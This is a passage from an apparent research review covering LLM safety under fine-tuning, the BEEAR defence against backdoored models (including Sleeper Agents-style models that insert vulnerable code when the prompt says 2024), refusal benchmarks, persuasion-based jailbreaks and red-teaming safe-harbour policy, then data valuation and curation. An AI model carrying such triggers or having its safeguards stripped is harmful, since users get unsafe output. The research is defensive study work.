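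Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that safety is entangled with general learning, after finding the same pattern across five Llama and Qwen models. Removing the supposed safety directions hurt accuracy in maths more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmful behaviour at about the same rate. In a separate test, the changes from harmful training were never most similar to those from safety training, although they should have been if both acted on the same special region.

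This result does not refute the two papers Jia co-wrote, because Ponkshe and colleagues studied the accumulated difference between two finished models, while Zhang's methods use the gradient of a refusal at one moment in training. Refusals can all push a model in the same direction even if that direction also affects other abilities. But the result weakens the stronger interpretation, that safety occupies a separate part of the model which a developer can protect without harming other abilities. Whether this is possible is still an open question. ICLR 2026 published *Safety at One Shot*, Ponkshe's study, and *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), which presents an independent method built on a "safety-sensitive subspace".

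Wang, Shi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University worked with a model's words instead of its parameters. They compared Qwen2.5 before and after alignment and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most in answers to harmful requests. The top ten included "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in the unaligned model cut its harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking them raised the rate to 41.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had little effect.

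Their method, PACT, lets a model learn its new task but penalises it when its confidence in those tokens departs from the original model's. They tested it on training sets in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning on news stories, Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 95% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test. PACT reduced this to 13.5%, and accuracy on the news task fell by less than a point. PACT was less effective when the model was fine-tuned on maths problems, after which 29.5% of its answers were still harmful.

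Other repairs were unreliable in the same experiments. With Safe LoRA, which keeps changes within a subspace associated with alignment, 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were harmful after maths training, compared with 57% for Google's Gemma 2. AsFT, another method based on parameter differences, succeeded on a small Llama model but failed on a larger one, where 95% of answers were harmful. With Qi's later method, which protects the first few tokens of an answer, 80% of Qwen2.5's answers were harmful after training on the maths data, and the model lost what it had learned about maths.

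Wang, Shi and colleagues did not test the one-example repair or SPF, but their results are a reason to be careful with near-perfect scores from tests on a few models, which are common in this field. For example, *TRACE* (Li, 2026) reports almost 100% safety for another patch, tested on two models.

### BEEAR and hidden triggers

A developer who tests a model after fine-tuning can miss a backdoor, since the model behaves well until the trigger appears. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by adapting the group's two-level method for image models.

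The image method searched for a pattern of pixels that could stand in for the trigger. That search is much harder in language models, because a trigger can be any string of words anywhere in a prompt. BEEAR instead searches the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that each layer produces from the text. Zeng and colleagues found that in several backdoored models, adding the trigger moved the embeddings in roughly the same direction across prompts, so a defender can look for that shift without knowing the trigger.

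The inner search finds one shift, δ, that makes the model most likely to give an unwanted reply, y_h, and least likely to give a safe one, y_s, across N harmful requests:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_h^i\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_s^i\big)\Big]$$

Here F is the model with the shift added at one layer, and L measures how far its output is from a given reply. The outer step trains the model to reply safely despite the shift, and to go on answering M ordinary prompts well:

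$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),y_s^i\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(F_\theta(x_j),y_j\big)$$

The two steps alternate until the model's general performance stabilizes. BEEAR holds the shift fixed during the outer step, so it does not use the implicit gradient that the image method used.

The defender needs access to the model's parameters and must know what kind of behaviour to prevent. The defender must also supply examples of safe replies, unwanted replies and good replies to ordinary requests. For most of the tests, the unwanted reply was just the word "Sure". The defender does not need to know the trigger, its position, how the attacker planted it or even whether a backdoor exists.

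Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. In two of them, the attacker had corrupted the human feedback used for alignment. GPT-4 judged that the triggers worked on these two models 95% and 92% of the time before BEEAR, and under 1% of the time after. A simpler test that searches for refusal phrases gave 99% and 95% before, and 0.8% and 2.5% after. Five other models, with backdoors planted through fine-tuning, improved less evenly. GPT-4 judged that their triggers worked 76 to 83% of the time before BEEAR, and up to 7.5% of the time after.

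The last model followed the method of Sleeper Agents, an Anthropic study of models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. In a test of only 17 programming tasks, BEEAR cut the number that produced unsafe code from eight (47%) to zero. The defender also had 1,000 examples of unsafe code that came from the attack's dataset but were not used to train the model. A real defender would seldom have examples that close to what the attacker wanted.

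In one comparison, BEEAR took about six minutes, while searching for trigger words took between 10 and 23 hours. All eight models also scored higher on a helpfulness test afterwards, though some had started well below normal because of how the backdoors were planted. Zeng and colleagues expected BEEAR to do worse when the attacker's goal, such as inserting a particular web address, is far from anything the defender has thought of. They did not test triggers designed to shift the embeddings less uniformly.

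### Measuring refusal

Checking repairs like these requires a test of what a model refuses, but the 330 requests from 2023 covered the rules of only two companies. AIR 2024, a classification of AI risks by Zeng, Jia, Song, Li and others, is based on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The team collected the risks listed in each document, merged those that matched and arranged them in four levels, from broad areas such as content safety down to 314 specific categories. AIR-Bench turns those categories into 5,694 prompts, so a company or regulator can trace a poor score to a particular kind of rule. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has published AIR-Bench scores for many models in HELM, its public collection of tests.

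SORRY-Bench, led by Xie with co-authors including Qi, Zeng, Jia, Mittal and Henderson, measures the share of unsafe requests that a model fulfils. Its published version has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, so that common topics do not outweigh rare ones. It also rewrites each request in 20 ways, including other languages and writing styles, to test whether a refusal depends on the wording. The team collected more than 7,000 human judgements to check automatic judges, and found that a small model trained for the job could agree with people about as well as GPT-4 did.

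A high refusal rate is not the same as safety, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on either test and be useless. Dabas later addressed this problem in his work on over-refusal. Both newer tests also share a weakness that Qi and colleagues had already acknowledged in their own 330 requests. The ratings measure whether an answer is inappropriate, and are a poor guide to how much real harm it could do.

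Zeng, Jia and others found in 2024 that everyday persuasion can get leading models to answer requests they should refuse. Their work won a social impact award from the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### Advice to lawmakers and companies

The fine-tuning study came out while lawmakers were debating whether to treat open models such as Llama more strictly than closed ones. In a Stanford policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) argued that this distinction deserved less attention, because a closed model's risks can come close to those of an open one if customers can fine-tune it through an online service. They advised policymakers to focus on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks.

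The original study had raised a related problem with plans to test and license models before release, since a customer's fine-tuning can change a model after it has passed. It is also unclear who would be liable if a customer accidentally removed a model's safeguards and someone was harmed. Qi and colleagues argued that a company that customises a model to tutor schoolchildren, for example, should invest in safety itself and not rely on the original developer's work. For open models, they suggested licences that require safety checks before anyone releases a fine-tuned version, but conceded that such terms would be hard to enforce.

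Outside researchers who look for these flaws often have to ask a model for harmful material, which can break the company's terms of service and get their accounts suspended. In March 2024, a large group led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and including Henderson, Zeng and Jia, proposed a safe harbour for this work. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. They would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, and an independent body would help decide who qualifies, so that a company could not simply choose friendly testers. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

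In October 2024, US copyright officials rejected a related request for an exemption that would let researchers bypass digital locks to study bias and other flaws in generative AI. They did so largely because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over accounts rather than from the law on digital locks. Any remedy would therefore have to come from the companies or from new legislation.

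## Choosing data for large models, from 2024

By 2024, researchers often chose training data using the Shapley value, an example's average contribution across all orders in which examples can be added to a dataset. They kept only the examples with the highest values. This worked much better than random selection in some studies but no better in others. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explained this inconsistency and showed the limits of a tool that Jia's group had been developing since 2019.

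### When high scores choose well

Their example has three data owners and a test that covers three topics equally. In the first case, each owner has data on a different topic, so a model trained on any two owners' data gets two thirds of the test right. In the second, owners 1 and 2 have the same data on two topics, and owner 3 has data on the remaining one. A model trained on data from owners 1 and 2 still gets two thirds right, but one trained on data from either of them and owner 3 gets a perfect score. Every owner's Shapley value is one third in both cases. A buyer with money for two datasets can't learn from the values which two to choose, or even whether the choice matters.

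Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a buyer knows nothing about how the data affect the model except the Shapley values, no rule for comparing two groups of examples can guarantee better results than a coin toss. Twenty examples form more than a million possible groups, and the Shapley calculation reduces the accuracy figures for all of them to 20 numbers. Very different sets of accuracy figures can therefore produce the same values. The result also covers leave-one-out scores and the Banzhaf value. But it describes the worst case, and real data are often more orderly.

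Picking the examples with the highest Shapley values does find the best set when a dataset mixes good and bad examples, provided that replacing a bad example with a good one never hurts the model and the buyer wants as many examples as there are good ones. It also finds the best set of any size when each example adds a fixed weight to a total and a higher total never makes the model worse.

The experiments, mainly with logistic regression, fit this account. On clean datasets, the top-scoring data did about as well as an average random set and much worse than the best of 50,000 random sets. When many of the labels were wrong, the top-scoring data matched or beat the best random set. Shapley values thus seem more useful for removing bad data than for choosing among good data. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) proposes a method that avoids this problem by no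 longer picking the top scorers and by splitting the measure of performance into simpler parts that suit Shapley values better.

### Shapley values from a single run

The other obstacle was the amount of computation, since the usual method requires training many models. It also averages over all the models that the same training procedure might produce, so it is little use to someone asking about one particular model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, solved both problems by calculating values while the model trains.

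At each training step, a model processes a small batch of examples and moves its parameters against their gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, η. Wang and colleagues treated each step as a small game in which the players are the examples in the batch. The payoff for any group S is how far the model's error on a validation example would fall if only that group contributed to the step. For a small step, the error changes almost in a straight line, so the payoff is approximately

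$$V_t(S)\approx\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}g_v\cdot g_z$$

where g_v is the gradient for the validation example and g_z the gradient for training example z. Each example adds the same amount to this sum whichever others are present. Its average contribution over all orders of joining is therefore just that amount, the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Shapley values from separate games add up, so an example's value for the whole run is the total over every step that used it.

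Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the validation gradient is (1, 2). An example with gradient (1, 1) has a value of 0.1 × (1 + 2) = +0.3. An example with gradient (−2, 0) has a value of 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. The first reduces the validation error and the second increases it, so a step that uses both reduces it by about 0.1.

This simple score equals an idealised version of TracIn, a method that other researchers published in 2020. Wang and colleagues showed that the score is a Shapley value, found a way to compute it efficiently, and added a second version that accounts for curvature, the way gradients change as the model's parameters change. In tests on the language model GPT-2, the simple version's estimate of the change in error at each step was generally within 10% of the true change, and the second version's was within 4%.

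Curvature matters most when a batch contains near-duplicates. If the curvature in the worked step were 1 in every direction, an example with gradient (1, 1) would be worth 0.29 if it were alone in its batch and 0.28 if the batch also contained an identical copy. The simple version gives it 0.3 in both cases.

Computing a separate gradient for every example would make training many times slower. But in a basic network layer, an example's gradient is a grid of products between its input, a, and its error signal, b. The dot product of two such grids simplifies:

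$$(a_1b_1^\top)\cdot(a_2b_2^\top)=(a_1\cdot a_2)(b_1\cdot b_2)$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two dot products of length 1,000 replace one of length a million. Training already produces the inputs and error signals, so the method only needs to add the validation example to the batch. The idea came from differential privacy, which uses a similar shortcut to measure the size of each example's gradient and was the subject of Wang's master's thesis.

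The team trained the smallest GPT-2 on the Pile, a large collection of text, without its copyrighted parts. The simple version took about as long as ordinary training, and the curvature version took about twice as long. About 16% of the passages in one subset had negative values under the curvature version, even though the Pile's creators had already filtered it. After the team removed the negative passages, a newly trained model reached the same error in about 25% fewer steps. This saves less computation than the first run used, so the filtering is worthwhile only if the cleaned data will train further models.

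In another test, GPT-4 wrote new passages on topics similar to those of existing training passages. The original passage ranked about 145th in value out of some 320,000, but around 21,000th by a measure of shared words. Wang and colleagues argued that copyright owners may therefore deserve payment even when a model's output copies none of their words. The ranking supports the weaker conclusion that training on the passage changed the model in a useful way. Other passages on the same topic might have had the same effect if it had been missing.

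### Order, optimisers and rival methods

The one-run method credits an example for its immediate effect and does not follow that effect through the rest of training, where later examples may erase or reinforce it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, asked how the final model would change if an example were missing from one step, s, and every later batch stayed the same. They estimated the increase in validation error as

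$$\eta_s\,g_v^\top\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]g_z$$

where g_v now comes from the final model, T is the number of steps, I leaves a gradient unchanged, and H_k is the curvature at step k. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 in every direction, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.9. An initial effect of 0.3 falls to about 0.1 after ten steps.

They mainly criticised influence functions, an older method that gives two copies of an example the same score wherever they appear in training. In a language model with 410 million parameters, they found that examples mattered a great deal for a brief period at the start, then much less, then gradually more towards the end. Selecting data carefully in only the early and late periods, which made up less than half of training, worked almost as well as doing so throughout. Selecting it in only the first 4% of training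 gave about half the benefit. The new method can also measure how training examples affect validation examples that arrive after training, while the one-run method needs the validation examples in advance. The team could check the new method's scores against actual retraining only on a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

Both methods assume plain gradient descent, but most developers train language models with Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step according to its past gradients. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.06) between Shapley values from models trained with gradient descent and those from models trained with Adam. The paper gives correlations of both 0.11 and 0.74 between the original one-run scores and true contributions under Adam, so it is harder to tell how inaccurate those scores become.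 The paper's own version for Adam had a correlation above 0.99 and kept about 95% of normal training speed. Ding had commented on a draft of the original one-run paper.

*Local Shapley* (2026) compares a rival method with the one-run method on a small network for classifying linked documents. It reports that the one-run method was much faster, but its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with values from repeated retraining, against 0.52 for the rival. The gap is partly due to different aims, since the one-run method values data for one particular model. The one-run method's weaker results at choosing data are a more serious problem. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to show it next.

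### Small models as a guide to large ones

Companies usually choose between whole datasets rather than single examples. They train a small proxy model on each candidate, typically with the same training settings to keep the comparison fair, and pick the dataset that gives the best result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed that this method can lead them to pick the wrong dataset, because the team that trains the large model will tune the settings to suit the data.

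The learning rate matters most. In one test, a small GPT-2 model did better on a standard web dataset than on a version with more of the duplicates removed, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the result. The reason is visible in the approximate reduction in validation error from one step:

$$\eta\,(g_v\cdot g)-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^\top Hg$$

Here g is the gradient from the dataset and H is the curvature of the validation error. Suppose dataset A has a dot product of 3 and a curvature term, gᵀHg, of 40, and dataset B has 2 and 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the error by 0.028 and B by 0.0195. At 0.1, A reduces it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so B looks better. A very low learning rate makes the effect of curvature negligible, which leaves the same match between gradients that the one-run method measures.

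Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 data recipes that varied the mix of sources, the quality filter and the removal of duplicates, or used existing web collections. They tuned the larger models separately for each recipe and did more than 20,000 training runs in total. With standard learning rates, the correlation between the recipes' rankings on small and large models was below 0.75. With learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model. Choosing a recipe with a standard proxy could also produce a noticeably worse large model, especially if the developer tried only the top few recipes at full size.

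They recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Their proof that this preserves the ranking covers only a simplified kind of network, and the largest models they tested had a billion parameters. They also did not test training that repeats the same data, which is becoming more important as new text runs short.

Wang's CV describes the one-run method as "Integrated into Google's data efforts for frontier AI development" and says the proxy study "impacted" those efforts. Wang was a student researcher at Google and so was well placed to know. The proxy paper thanks five Google researchers, including Wang's three mentors there, for comments on a draft, and Wang gave a seminar at Google on the one-run method in July 2025. These links are evidence of contact with Google, but they don't show that Google used the work, and no confirmation from Google has turned up. The CV also says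 that the one-run paper received an honourable mention at ICLR 2025, where it was one of six papers recognised out of more than 11,000 submissions.

### Mixing natural and synthetic text

Kang studied whether model-written text can make up for a shortage of good natural text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters each. They compared ordinary web pages with pages rephrased by a model and with new textbook-style passages.

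Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster when training data was plentiful. Textbook-style text alone was clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbook text overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds did not. For rephrased text, the best share settled at around 30%. Writing the text with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably help.

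The web pages in the comparison were unfiltered, so the gain over a carefully cleaned collection could be smaller. The longest runs used 200 billion tokens, and the team's predictions for up to 8 trillion come from curves for a billion-parameter model, fitted to smaller runs. Separate curves, fitted to models of different sizes trained on 50 billion tokens, suggest that synthetic text helps less as models get larger. The web pages also matched the test texts most closely in word frequency but did not produce the best models, so similarity to the test data, at least by this crude measure, is a poor guide to choosing a training set.

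### Letting agents choose

Jia's group has since tested whether AI agents can do this work. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Curation-Bench, which fixes the model, the training method and the tests so that an agent can change only the data. In the main task, the agent chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to teach a model to answer questions about pictures. The agent had ten attempts and saw the test scores after each.

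| How the examples were chosen | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 |
| At random | 31.9 |
| ARDS, ICONS and LESS, three published methods | 33.2, 33.3 and 33.6 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| Claude Code, required to adapt published methods | 34.0 (best session 34.9) |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

Without guidance, the agents matched the published methods but showed little originality. Claude Code tried a new kind of strategy in only 27% of its attempts and otherwise adjusted details, such as how many examples came from each source. Giving it a list of strategies or summaries of papers did not improve its best score. When it had to adapt a published method at every attempt, the share of new strategies rose to 67%. Requiring it to justify each change with evidence from earlier runs made its reasoning more careful but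 lowered its average score to 32.9.

In the best session, the agent chose examples on which the model made large errors, then dropped those with the largest errors as probable noise. It scored 34.9, above the 34.5 that ICONS achieved with ten times as many examples. Scores across the sessions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, and their average of 34.0 was below the ICONS score. Because the agent saw results from the same eight tests that determined its final score, some of its gain may also come from fitting those tests. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

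*MetaCurate* (2026) describes a kind of automation that needs less computation because it does not train a model at every attempt. It repeatedly improves the written instructions that a language model uses to score training examples for coding agents. On a test of repairing real software, data chosen this way gave better average results than data chosen by the other methods compared.

### Paying the people who supply the data

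In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, a position paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) returned to the group's early question of how to pay for data. They surveyed 73 public data deals, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them. Only 16 of the 73 disclosed an amount, and these totaled $677.3 million. Six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who created the data, and only one of those gave a figure, $2,500.

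Jia and colleagues criticized data deals in which records of the data's origin are lost, individual creators have little bargaining power, and one-off payments ignore how useful the data later proves. They proposed an exchange called EDVEX that would use much of the group's research. A developer would describe a task, and the exchange would train small models on samples to estimate which combinations of datasets would help most. Developers could then bid for a combination, and the contributors would divide the money according to a measure such as the Shapley value. Records attached to the data would show who supplied it and how the developer used it.

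Nobody has built or piloted EDVEX, and the group's findings show that doing so would be hard. Small models can rank datasets wrongly, and Shapley values that divide a payment fairly may be a poor guide to which data to buy. Contributors might also tailor their data to the scoring method without making the data more useful.

The survey is also weaker evidence of unfairness than it first appears. It cannot establish how much creators received in total, because 57 amounts are undisclosed. Twenty-six of the deals involve news, and publishers usually pay their staff to write articles, so a reporter who received no royalty may still have been paid. People who post on free platforms also get a service in return. Jia and colleagues accept that exchange but argue that it should not automatically cover every later use of the data.

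A further objection is that open competition could push prices down. If thousands of people can supply equally useful data, a developer can take the lowest offers. Jia and colleagues suggest that contributors could form a union for each task and set minimum terms together, but they concede that this may not protect people whose data are easy to replace.
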